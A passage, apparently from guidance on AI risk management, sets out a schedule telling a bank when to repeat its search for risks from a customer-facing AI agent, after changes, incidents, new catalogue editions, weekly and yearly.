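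The bank also needs to decide when to search again. The EU code offers a useful model, since signatories reassess their safety frameworks at least once a year, and sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests that the risks are no longer acceptable. The bank could use these rules:

| What happens | What the bank does |
|---|---|
| It changes the model, a tool, a payment limit or the group of customers | Repeats all four methods for whatever the change affects |
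| It has a loss or near miss, or hears of one at a bank with a similar agent | Looks for the cause in its risk register within a week, and searches the research if the cause is missing |
| A catalogue it used comes out in a new edition | Checks the new and altered entries |
| An ordinary week passes | Spends two hours scanning |
| Twelve months pass since the last full search | Repeats the whole search, with new people in at least half of the panel's seats |

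The new panel members should answer the open question before they see the old register.
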